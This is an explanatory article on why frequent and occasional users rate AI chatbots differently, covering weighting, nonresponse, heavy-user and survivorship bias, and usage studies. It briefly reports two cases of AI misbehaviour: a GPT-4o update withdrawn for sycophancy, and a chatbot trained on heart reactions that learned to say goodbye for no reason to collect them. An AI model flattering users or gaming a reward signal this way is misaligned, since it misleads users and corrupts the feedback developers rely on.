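# Why regular users and casual users give different feedback on AI models

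## What user feedback is and how two groups of users can come to disagree

User feedback on an AI model is anything its users convey to the developer about its answers, intentionally or not. Developers use it to choose between versions of a model and to train new ones. This works well enough when users broadly want the same thing, but sometimes they don't. Suppose a company gives a small share of its users a warmer, wordier version of its chatbot for a week. Newcomers press thumbs-up more often than those who still have the old version. People who use the chatbot every working day press thumbs-down, and some write in to complain that the answers are padded and that a format they had built a routine around is gone. The test includes more newcomers than daily users, so the average rating rises. Whether the company should release the new version depends a good deal on why the two groups disagree,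 which a week of average ratings can't show.

### The forms that feedback takes

A thumbs rating is an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives to one response. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, most commonly through thumbs, often with a list of preset reasons or a box for free text. The products almost always asked what had gone wrong and much less often what had gone right. In tests with 13 eBay buyers and sellers, some people thought the button rated the text in front of them, while others thought it rated the whole feature. When given a more serious problem to report, some first looked for a menu or customer support instead of using the thumbs. Written complaints may therefore concern problems that thumbs ratings miss.

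Few people press either button, and the share depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, the reaction they studied. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, thumbs appeared on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such ratings at all. Counting messages is different from counting people because somebody who talks to a chatbot forty times a month has forty times as many chances to press a button as somebody who talks to it once.

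In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers to the same question and the user picks the better one. This is somewhat less vague than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it only ranks the two answers, so a user may pick a bad answer because the other is worse.

Developers can also read the user's next message. "No, I meant the other file" is a complaint even though the user pressed no button. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort such replies into good, bad and unknown, and by July 2025 the good ones outnumbered the bad by more than four to one. This method covers many more conversations than thumbs ratings do. In the programmers' tool it covered about 67% of them, and the rest had only one user message, so there was no reply to read. The results probably give more weight to frequent users, because they leave more follow-up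 messages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot during 2024 and found that people who used it on more days also sent more messages per conversation. The feedback in these messages is also an imperfect guide for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training models on what the messages said helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

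Finally, there are return visits, meaning whether somebody comes back the next day or the next week. Han and colleagues compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they returned. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in days 8 to 14 were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and they cover only newcomers, so they don't show whether a heart from somebody in their third year of use predicts anything.

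### Choosing a version and training one

To decide on a release, a developer typically runs an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. After offline evaluations, expert testing and safety checks, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, had done well in such a test. The result is an average over the people who took part, so it can improve even if the new version is worse for a sizeable group of them.

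Feedback enters training through a reward model, which a developer trains on human judgements to score responses. Its scores then steer the training of an AI system. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million examples, one in ten of which had a heart. It estimates the probability that a user would give a candidate answer a heart, given the conversation so far. The chatbot then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Han and colleagues combined the heart score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, a rise from roughly 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand messages. It had also developed a tendency to say goodbye for no reason, because users often give a heart as a conversation ends.

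The same reward model can also inform release decisions. Its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions that live tests had measured across ten earlier versions. This strong correlation shows only that the score predicts hearts, which came disproportionately from emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Through a reward model, the preferences of people who react shape the answers everyone gets, including a user who has never pressed a heart and wants a spreadsheet formula. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone.

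### What "long-standing" and "casual" run together

In the invented case, "daily users" describes how often people use the chatbot and "newcomers" describes how recently they started, so one person can be both. A regular user uses a system on many days in a given period, and an occasional or casual user does so on few. Tenure is the time since a person first signed up for or first used the system, and a long-standing user has high tenure. Researchers have used either measure to group users. Hicke and Tomlinson counted active days over six months, classing 1–10 days as low activity and 26 or more as high. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Index report on users of its Claude models, split people by whether they had signed up at least six months earlier.

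| | Signed up recently | Signed up long ago |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses it on many days** | A student who signed up six weeks ago and has revised with it every day since | A programmer who has used it every working day for two years |
| **Uses it on few days** | Someone who tried it last week on a friend's advice and has asked two questions | A retired teacher who opened an account two years ago and asks for a recipe every month or so |

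The student would count as a high-activity user in the Copilot study and a low-tenure user in Anthropic's, while the retired teacher would count as low-activity and high-tenure. Frequency and tenure are easy to confuse because they go together on average. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up for ChatGPT earlier have consistently sent more messages per weekly active user than people who signed up later. Use per active user also grew within every sign-up group, which they attribute to better models and to people gradually discovering new uses. Some of that growth could also come from light users dropping out, since the average includes only people who are still active.

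Skill, meaning how well somebody gets what they want out of the system, does not necessarily follow from either. The student may ask the same kind of question every day without getting better at it, while somebody who writes briefs for a living may do well on the first afternoon. Length of exposure is the time a person has spent with the particular version under test. When a new version comes out, the programmer and the friend's recruit both start with no exposure to it, although the programmer has had more exposure to the old one.

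### Three explanations of a gap

Daily users may have differed from casual users from the start. Many of them might be programmers who want short answers and would have disliked the chatty version on their first day too. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this for behaviour by comparing the first quarter of each person's active days on Copilot with the last quarter. They left out everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, so the remaining users were probably new. People who would become highly active already used the chatbot differently in their early conversations. Individuals then changed little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%, while the differences between activity levels were about ten times larger. This is good evidence that heavy users are not simply light users who have learned. But the study did not measure approval, and someone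 can keep asking the same questions while growing tired of the answers. To check approval in the same way, a developer would need ratings from everyone's first week, sorted later by how often each person went on to use the product.

Departures can produce the gap even if new sign-ups have the same tastes as earlier ones had. Suppose the old version was terse, and that of 100 people who joined two years ago, 50 liked terse answers and 50 wanted more conversation. If 40 of those who wanted conversation have since left, 60 people remain, and 50 of them like the terse style. The company then releases a chatty version. New sign-ups split evenly over it, as the original 100 would have, but the long-standing users oppose it by five to one, even though nobody has changed their mind. The gap can also form without anyone closing an account, if dissatisfied daily users start coming once a month and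 so join the occasional group.

Survivorship bias is the error that arises because only people who kept using a system can be asked about it. Anthropic names it as a limit on its finding that long-standing users had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than other users. The gap was still about 4 points after the analysis controlled for task, model, type of use and country. Practice might explain the gap, but so might the kind of person who adopts a technology early, and Anthropic does not observe people who signed up a year ago and stopped. Adding more controls of the same sort would not help much, because the analysis compares different people at a single point in time.

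Some evidence suggests that people who keep using a chatbot differ early on from those who leave. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, modelled how long people kept using a chatbot and found that those who varied their requests more in their first sessions tended to stay longer. They could tell users apart only by scrambled internet addresses, so some people who seemed to leave may have just changed networks. Variety of requests also doesn't measure satisfaction. To find out whether dissatisfied users left, a developer has to keep the ratings of everyone who started, including the last ratings from those who left, or ask the people who left.

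The remaining possibility is that individual people change as they use a model. A daily user learns where the model fails, which a newcomer has not had the chance to do. Habituation, the fading of a response to something pleasant or striking with repeated exposure, would make a compliment at the top of an answer pleasant at first but tiresome by the fiftieth time. People may also grow attached to the old version's manner, or come to expect more. Habituation should make approval of a new version start high and fall, whereas attachment to the old one should make it start low and recover. Rising expectations would lower ratings of the old version as well. These patterns are predictions, and the closest measurements come from tests of ordinary software.

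*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN homepage that replaced a button leading to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, which looked like success. But the gain in button clicks shrank rapidly day by day, and the researchers concluded that people had been clicking in confusion until they learned what the button now did. Microsoft stopped the experiment. The researchers use "novelty effect" for an early gain that fades and "primacy effect" for engagement that grows as people adopt a change.

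Plotting results by each person's number of days with the new version seems the obvious way to look for such effects, but Sadeghi and colleagues warn against trusting the plot. The people who reach a fifth day of exposure are probably the most loyal users, so a trend may reflect who is left in the sample. A design that they credit to Hohnhold and colleagues avoids this with a late start. It divides users at random into three groups. One keeps the old version throughout, another gets the new version in week one, and the last switches to it only in week two. The comparison then falls within week two:

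effect of longer exposure = week-two average of the early starters − week-two average of the late starters

Both groups now have the same version in the same week, and the early starters were chosen at random. If the early starters like it less than the others do, their extra week with it is the likely reason.

### When a better sample helps

Suppose 70% of occasional users and 30% of regular users like the new version, and these shares will be the same next year. A test that reaches too many occasional users will then overestimate how popular the new version is, but the company can correct this without waiting. It can recruit more regular users, or weight each group by its share of the target population, the people whose opinion the test is meant to measure.

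Suppose instead that all users are alike, and that 70% of them approve in the first week and 45% in the third month. A random sample of a million users, surveyed after a week, would put approval at about 70% with almost no margin of error, but the company would still be wrong if it expected the same approval in the third month. It needs a longer test, because a better sample would still measure only first-week approval.

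Accounting for users who have left requires a different method, because even a careful sample of current users excludes them. A longer test can also miss them unless the developer keeps track of everyone who started it. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that this is manageable for clicks, because a person who stops visiting makes no clicks and the analyst can enter a zero. Missing ratings are harder to handle, because the analyst has no equivalent number to enter for the opinion of someone who has stopped visiting.

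## The arithmetic of who gets counted

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ten are regular users who have 20 conversations a month each, and the other 90 are occasional users who have one each. When the company asks about a new version, four of the ten regular users (40%) and 63 of the 90 occasional users (70%) approve of it. Everyone answers honestly, and nobody changes their mind. The company gets 67% approval if it counts each user once, but about 49% if it counts each user's answer once for every conversation they had that month.

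### People and conversations

A user-weighted average counts each person once. Of the 100 people, 4 regulars and 63 occasional users approve, so approval is 67%. If we count each conversation once instead, the average is conversation-weighted. The ten regulars have 200 conversations in the month and the 90 occasional users have 90, so the regulars supply 69% of the total. People who approve account for 143 of the 290 conversations (80 from regulars and 63 from occasional users), so approval is 49%.

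Both figures are correct. The 67% is the share of users who like the new version, and the 49% is the share of logged conversations that come from those users. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will be pleased needs the first figure, while one that cares about most of the actual use of its product has reason to look at the second. It is a mistake to sample conversations from the logs and then report the result as the share of users who like the new version.

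Statisticians call this size bias. Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, explain it with a survey of students who had lunch in a cafeteria. Of the students, 20% ate alone, 30% sat at a table of two, 30% at a table of three and 20% at a table of four. If there were 100 students, they filled 20 tables of one, 15 of two, 10 of three and five of four, so 40% of the tables had one person, although only 20% of the students ate alone. A table of four has four chances to appear in a survey of students, much as a regular user has 20 chances to appear in a sample of conversations. The average user of the invented chatbot has 2.9 conversations a month, but the average conversation comes from somebody who has about 14.

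The gap between the two averages has a simple formula. Let n be the number of conversations a person has, let y be 1 if the person approves and 0 otherwise, and let E stand for an average over people. Then:

conversation-weighted average = E[ny] / E[n] = E[y] + Cov(n, y) / E[n]

The first fraction is the share of conversations that are with approving users. The covariance Cov(n, y) is E[ny] − E[n]E[y], which is negative when people who use the chatbot more tend to approve less. Here E[ny] is 1.43, E[n] is 2.9 and E[y] is 0.67, so the covariance is 1.43 − 2.9 × 0.67 = −0.513. Dividing this by 2.9 gives −0.177, and adding that to 0.67 gives the 49% found above.

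By this formula, a lopsided sample does not skew the average when use and approval are unrelated. If the regulars also approved at 70%, the covariance would be zero and both averages would be 70%, even though ten people would still supply most of the conversations. How much the weighting matters depends on how far the groups disagree. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for A/B tests. If a change has the same effect on every user, an average per user and active day gives an unbiased estimate of that effect, whichever users visit during the test.

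### Unequal willingness to rate

So far the company has known everyone's opinion. In practice it knows the opinion of people who press a button, and the two groups may not press it equally often. Suppose regulars rate 1% of their conversations and occasional users rate 5% of theirs. In a population of 2,000 with the same proportions, the regulars then submit 40 ratings, 16 of them positive, and the occasional users submit 90, of which 63 are positive. Approval reads 79 out of 130, or 61%. Other response rates give other answers:

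| Regulars rate | Occasional users rate | Regulars' share of ratings | Approval reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of conversations | 1% of conversations | 92% | 42% |
| 1% | 1% | 69% | 49% |
| 1% | 5% | 31% | 61% |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 68% |

Each person counts in proportion to their number of ratings, which is their conversations multiplied by their response rate. Occasional users have a twentieth as many conversations as regular users, so the thumbs figure matches the user-weighted 67% only if they are 20 times as likely to rate each one. If they are even more likely than that, the figure overshoots. The covariance formula still holds if n stands for a person's ratings instead of their conversations. Survey statisticians have long known this in another form. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits Bethlehem (1988) with the result that nonresponse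 bias depends on the covariance between people's answers and their probability of responding.

Nobody can tell which way a thumbs score errs without knowing the separate response rates of regular and occasional users, which providers seldom publish. Some figures exist for all users together. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users of Meta's public BlenderBot 3 chatbot gave a thumbs rating at least once, and 19% of conversations contained one. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the bot's messages in ordinary conversations and 1.5% in adversarial ones, defined as those in which more than 5% of messages had set off a safety filter. Willingness to rate can therefore vary a good deal within one product, though these figures compare types of conversation, not how often people came back.

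Other researchers warn about the problem without being able to measure it. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, notes that some types of users may be more critical than others or rate at different rates, so it also used a language model to judge whether each task was complete. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports its research assistant wrote and measured success by clicks on links instead. At least 15% of reports from one of its tools received clicks, and people who clicked were more likely to return than people who gave a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. It cautions against comparing rates in rated conversations with rates in general traffic but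 treats trends within the ratings as informative, which assumes that the mix of people who rate stays roughly the same from month to month.

Knowing each group's response rate would still not be enough if people's opinions affect whether they respond. Suppose that in both groups, people who like the new version rate 1% of their conversations and people who dislike it rate 3%. Measured approval would then be 24%, lower than true approval in either group. Adjusting the mix of regular and occasional users would not bring the figure close to true approval, because the ratings within each group are already skewed.

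LinkedIn ran into several of these problems in its user surveys. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, write the error from nonresponse as

population average − respondents' average = (1 − r) × (nonrespondents' average − respondents' average)

where r is the response rate. When LinkedIn surveyed users inside its mobile app, r was about 0.6%, so the respondents' average was off by nearly the whole difference between people who answered and people who didn't. Raising r to 5% would hardly help if that difference stayed the same. In the United States, 0.96% of active job seekers responded but only 0.16% of other members. Their scores also differed by 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100 that measures willingness to recommend the product. Reweighting the answers by job-seeking status and activity lowered the American score by about 6.5 points and the German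 one by about 11. The same researchers point out that people who dislike a redesign are more likely to answer a survey about the new version than about the old one. A before-and-after comparison can thus contain two different errors that do not cancel out.

Frequency of use also affects who receives the question. If a product picks a share r of its active users each day, someone active on n days has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of receiving it at least once, which is close to nr when r is small. With r at 1%, a regular user of the invented chatbot who comes on 20 days has an 18% chance, and an occasional user who comes on one day has a 1% chance. Regular users are still more likely to be surveyed if everyone is limited to a single survey. Duan and colleagues explain that rest periods between surveys can even skew the sample toward light users. Heavy users come up for selection sooner, then become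 ineligible for up to 90 days, and the people available in the meantime are disproportionately light users.

### Heavy-user bias in short tests

A short A/B test can overrepresent frequent users even though it doesn't survey anyone, because people enter it only when they use the product. This error is called heavy-user bias. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on a random half of days. A one-day test would include all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so daily visitors would make up about two thirds of the participants but only half of the website's users.

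Someone who uses the product on any given day with probability p stays away for k days in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of visiting at least once in those k days is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For someone who visits on half of all days, this chance is above 99% after a week. For someone who visits about once a month, it is 21% after a week and 38% after two.

The chatbot with 10 regulars and 90 occasional users shows what this does to an approval figure. Suppose each conversation falls on a separate day, which makes p two thirds for regulars and one in thirty for the others. Suppose also that everyone who turns up gives one honest verdict. The expected results are:

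| Length of test | Occasional users included so far | Regulars among participants | Approval among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 69% | 49% |
| 7 days | 21% | 34% | 60% |
| 14 days | 38% | 23% | 63% |
| 30 days | 64% | 15% | 66% |
| No time limit | 100% | 10% | 67% |

Each participant counts once, so this is a user-weighted average, but after one day it equals the conversation-weighted average. The user-weighted average then rises steadily over the month because the people who liked the new version were slower to arrive. Someone looking at a graph of it might wrongly conclude that people were growing to like the new version.

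A test at the Chinese messaging platform WeChat moved in the opposite direction. In *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, Wang, Huang and Han (2025) describe a nine-day test, with 333,870 participants, of a search ranking that put content people had viewed in the previous week first. The new ranking significantly increased how often people clicked on results in the first four days, but had no significant effect from the fifth day on. Over the nine days, the share of heavy content consumers in the sample fell and the share of dormant users rose. Heavy consumers had more viewing history for the ranking to use, so it plausibly helped them most. The researchers think it unlikely that people were learning to use the new ranking, since the change was hard to notice, and they say only that the changing mix "partially explains" the early result. Chance alone is a less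 likely explanation than it would be in a smaller test. An analyst who stopped on day four would have recommended a launch that the full nine days did not support.

This does not happen in every test. Wang, Huang and Han also looked back at 600 WeChat experiments that had run for more than three weeks on average, long enough for the measured effect to settle. They treated the settled results as the truth, which meant that 90 of the changes had an effect and 510 did not. Experimenters usually stop once the sample is large enough to detect the smallest effect they care about. By that point, over 70% of the experiments already had a reasonably representative sample. Stopping there would have detected 35.6% of the real effects and raised a false alarm for 11.3% of the changes that had none. Waiting until every type of user had at least an estimated 90% chance of having appeared raised detection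 to 48.9% and cut false alarms to 8.0%. Some of the extra detections may come from having more data, but more data would not by itself reduce false alarms. The 600 experiments were also not typical, since they had all run unusually long.

### Why waiting helps slowly, and a correction

In the example with the half-time visitors, running the test longer quickly solves the problem. The number who haven't yet visited halves every day, and after a week fewer than one of the 100 is missing on average. But real products also have users who come once a month, once a year or hardly ever, so even a long test is likely to miss some of them.

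Suppose people's daily probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of users still missing after k days is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which works out to 1/(k + 1). After 14 days a fifteenth of all users are missing, and after 28 days a twenty-ninth, so doubling the length of the test only about halves the missing share. The people with a high p have all turned up by then. Most of those still missing have a p below roughly 1/k, and how many such people there are depends on how many users hardly ever come. Wang and colleagues show that for a common type of metric the bias is approximately

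bias ≈ true effect × f(0) / k

where f(0) is the density of users whose daily probability is close to zero. If a product has no such users, this term disappears and the remaining error shrinks faster. In their experience many websites have a lot of them.

The metric in this result is an average per user per day that counts a day without a visit as zero. People who never visit during the test would have contributed only zeros, so leaving them out makes the effect look larger than it is. This happens even if the change affects everyone equally on the days they visit. Leaving them out skews an approval percentage only if they would have answered differently from the people who visited.

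Since the error follows a known pattern, it is possible to subtract most of it. Call the result of a k-day test h(k) and suppose it equals the true effect plus b/k, for some unknown b. Multiplying by k gives k times the true effect plus b. A test one day shorter, multiplied by k − 1, gives k − 1 times the true effect plus the same b. Subtracting one from the other leaves the true effect:

corrected estimate = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

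If the probabilities are evenly spread and the true effect is 1/3, a 14-day test should show 0.357 on average and a 13-day test 0.359. Multiplying each average by its test's number of days gives 5.000 and 4.667, a difference of 0.333.

Dropping only the last day would make the estimate depend heavily on that day. Wang and colleagues therefore drop each day in turn, recalculate without it, and use the average of the results as h(k − 1). This is a version of the jackknife, a long-established technique that repeats a calculation with parts of the data left out. The intuition is that leaving out a day removes everyone who came only on that day, and if many people came only once, many more have probably not come yet.

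Across 100 runs of a simulation with 1,000 users in each arm, 14 days and a true effect of 1/3, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, or about 7% of the effect. After the correction, the average error was −0.002, which is within the margin of error of zero. In a second simulation, which included a novelty effect, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.037. The correction reduced this only to 0.013, because it removes only the error that comes from which users have turned up.

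The derivation assumes that one person's results do not depend on which version other people have, which is doubtful for products whose users talk to each other. It also assumes that each person has a fixed daily probability of visiting, that the effect of the tested change on that person stays the same from day to day, and that the change does not alter how often people visit. The last assumption is a particular concern with chatbots, because a version that people find charming or annoying could well change how soon they come back. The two arms of the test would then contain different mixes of people, and comparing them would no longer isolate the effect of the version. Wang and colleagues advise checking whether the average number of active days is the same in both arms before using the method. They report that most experiments they know of do not change this average much, but their experience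 comes from software such as search engines and operating systems.

How much a skewed sample affects decisions also varies. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, who work on the same kind of tests at Microsoft, studied errors that arise when a change has a different effect at weekends. They found that the bias in their usual analysis method was generally too small to change the decision to release. WeChat's search test shows that a skewed sample can reverse a decision, most plausibly when the feature under test depends on how much somebody has used the product before, as a chatbot's memory of past conversations would.

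### Counting only the people who stayed

A survey can miss people who have not come yet, which is heavy-user bias, and people who have left for good, which is survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a chatbot, and after a month 500 are satisfied and 500 are not. If 80% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones stay, 400 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users remain. A survey of everyone who remains, with a perfect response rate, would show 80% satisfaction, up from 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the same shares of each group stay for another month, 320 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied users remain, and satisfaction reaches 94%.

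The covariance formula also applies here, with a person's probability of staying in place of the number of conversations. The average probability of staying is 0.5 and its covariance with satisfaction is 0.15, so average satisfaction among those who stay is 0.5 + 0.15/0.5 = 0.8.

New users have the opposite effect, lowering overall satisfaction. If 500 more people join after the first month and half of them are satisfied, overall satisfaction is 65%. If a marketing campaign brings in 1,000 instead, it is 60%. The company would see a lower score after a successful campaign, even though no existing user had become less happy. Hicke and Tomlinson found something similar in behaviour on Bing Copilot, where they traced trends across the whole user population to differences between people who had started at different times.

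The 80% and 20% in this example are deliberately far apart. *Reading Between the Lines* gives a rough idea of a real case, Google's internal chat tool for programmers. It compared how positive or negative people's messages were in one four-week period with whether they used the tool at all in the next four weeks. People who did not return had been more negative, but the correlation was only 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. If half of all users were satisfied and half stayed, a correlation of 0.15 would raise measured satisfaction from 50% to about 58% after one round of departures, rather than to 80%.

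The true figure for consumer chatbots could be higher. The study included only people who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, so it left out anyone who gave up after a few bad answers. It also used a language model's reading of programmers' tone to measure satisfaction, which is a noisy measure, and noise tends to weaken a correlation. Google's programmers may have had fewer alternatives than people choosing between free apps.

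A survey of a new version can miss people who still use the product. When LinkedIn replaced its mobile app in 2015, Duan and colleagues could survey only people who had installed the new one. A year later, about 5% of users were still on the old app, and they differed from the others in how much they used LinkedIn and the scores they gave it.

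## What usage logs show about regular and occasional users

Who gets counted matters more if regular and occasional users differ a lot. Companies that run chatbots keep records of millions of conversations, and a few have published comparisons of their users. The records contain few opinions, but they can show whether the two groups ask for different things and whether regular users differ only in having more practice.

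### What regular users do differently

The most detailed comparison is the Bing Copilot study by Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), which grouped people by their number of active days from April to September 2024. Most people used Copilot on very few days, so a simple random sample would have included hardly any regulars. The researchers therefore sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, grouping together everyone with 50 or more. The sample had 11,905 users and about 813,000 conversations. To compare groups, they averaged over each person's active days and then over people, so someone with hundreds of conversations counted no more than someone with three.

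A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the conversations by purpose and subject. People who were active on 26 or more days had more conversations per day than people who were active on ten or fewer. They also wrote longer sentences, which the researchers treat as a rough measure of complexity. Regulars asked more often about programming and writing, and less often about travel, the home and gadgets:

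| Subject | Share of conversations, 1–10 active days | Share of conversations, 26 or more active days |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Home and auto | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% |

Professional writing was more than twice as common among regular users as among occasional users, but the two groups' subjects mostly overlapped. Across all thirty subjects, about 15% of the regular users' conversations would have to change subject to match the occasional users' mix.

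Regular users also completed more of their tasks, according to the same language model. The gap was 19 percentage points for summaries, 15 for translations and conversions, and 8 for analysis, but less than 4 for looking up a fact. When people only wanted to reach a website, regular users did about 5 points worse.

The completion figures are less reliable than the others. Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled the same 300 conversations by hand and agreed on only 62% of the labels. Their kappa was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The language model agreed with one of them 52% of the time and with the other 39%. The test was harder than everyday use because it contained equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partly completed and not completed. The researchers estimate that the model would agree with them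 on 72% and 81% of conversations if the labels appeared in their usual proportions.

Much of the disagreement came from conversations without a specific task. When someone typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help, one researcher tended to count the task as completed and the other did not. The language model often labelled such exchanges incomplete, so the researchers treat its labels mainly as a sign of how specific a request was. Regular users may therefore make more specific requests without getting better answers.

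### Whether practice explains the difference

Hicke and Tomlinson compared people's first and last quarters on Copilot and found that future regular users already stood out early on, rather than starting out like everyone else. Individuals' message complexity rose by only 6–10% and their task completion by 0–2%, which is about a tenth of the differences between activity groups. Over the same six months, Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did.

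In the first ten days of the study, 62% of conversations were simple factual look-ups, and in 6% users asked Copilot to write something. In the last ten days, the shares were 49% and 12%. Some of this shift could come from new users who differed from existing ones, so the totals alone could overstate how much individual people were discovering more ambitious uses.

To check, the researchers grouped people by when they started using Copilot, looking only at those who had used it on one to four days and so had little time to change. Those who started later already behaved differently from those who started in spring. The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across the population but fell among individuals who were active on 11–25 days.

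The study's design may have exaggerated the population trend. The researchers left out everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, so the sample for 1 April consisted almost entirely of newcomers, most of whom would rarely return. Those who became regulars probably supplied a growing share of each day's conversations over the following months. That would push the averages toward regular users' behaviour even if every month's newcomers were alike. The check on people with one to four active days avoids most of this problem, but it would still include someone who started in late September and came every day, because they would have had only a few active days by the end of the study.

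Comparing quarters also misses learning that happens quickly. For someone with 40 active days, the first quarter lasts ten days, and people seem to settle into habits well before then. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* examines the opening messages of about 140,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and separates what people asked for from how they phrased it. In "Please write a story about a dog", the story is the request and "please" is part of the phrasing.

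People with at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two new kinds for every three conversations, but almost stopped using new kinds of phrasing. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the average user had made about 14 kinds of request after 20 conversations but had used only three or four kinds of phrasing, two of them within the first five conversations.

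Early phrasing also tended to last. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The researchers interpret this as priming, in which early attempts shape later ones, but people who are consistently polite would show the same pattern without it. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving each person a different baseline in their statistical model. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because early politeness is itself a product of that baseline, and they accept that their data can't support causal claims.

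Another result from the same study bears more directly on learning. Users' phrasing grew more like their own earlier phrasing but no closer to anyone else's. If they were discovering what works best, and roughly the same things worked for most of them, their phrasing should have converged. Copilot users also settled into narrower habits, as the number of different purposes and subjects they brought to the chatbot fell by about 10–30% between their first and last quarters.

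These prompting habits can weaken when the model changes. When 246 WildChat users who were used to GPT-3.5 tried GPT-4, their first messages to it differed from their recent GPT-3.5 messages about as much as a beginner's messages differ from one another. But these users had chosen to try the new model, so they may have been more willing to experiment than most.

### Long-standing users on Claude

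Practice seems to matter more in Anthropic's results for people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier. In one week of February 2026, these users were 7 percentage points more likely than newer ones to use Claude for work. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% for the newest users. The average time since sign-up was longest for tasks such as AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for startups, and shortest for tasks such as writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting party food.

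Some of their 5-point lead in successful conversations could come from their choice of tasks, since checking a score and revising a manuscript have different failure rates. When Anthropic compared the groups within narrowly defined tasks, such as financial analysis of particular companies, the gap shrank to about 3 points, so task choice seems to explain some of it. The other controls left a gap of about 4 points and didn't reduce it further.

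Anthropic regards the remaining gap as consistent with learning by doing. It also found that long-standing users went through more rounds of revision with Claude and were less likely to hand over a whole task. But it acknowledges that the gap could also come from early adopters' characteristics or survivorship bias. Claude's verdicts might also be biased towards definite requests, as GPT-4o-mini's were. Comparing people doing the same task would reduce this bias but might not remove it, since one person can describe a task much more clearly than another.

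### How much of each explanation survives

The two studies can both be right, because Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals over time, whereas Anthropic compared different people in a single week. Everyone with exactly a year's tenure in February 2026 had signed up in February 2025. If the people who signed up that month were unusual, Anthropic's data can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of a year's practice.

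Frequency of use may also explain part of Anthropic's gap. Anthropic sampled conversations, so regular users count for more in its figures, and it did not control for how often people used Claude. Suppose regular users succeed in 72% of conversations and occasional users in 60%, however long they have used Claude. If regular users supply 70% of conversations among long-standing users and 40% among newer ones, long-standing users will succeed in 68.4% of conversations and newer users in 64.8%. This gap of 3.6 points is close to the one Anthropic found, but it comes entirely from the different shares of regular users in the two groups.

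If people learn to use Claude at the pace suggested by the Copilot results, six months of practice would account for at most about half of the 4 points. Copilot itself may have improved during those months, which would account for part of the 0–2% rise in completion.

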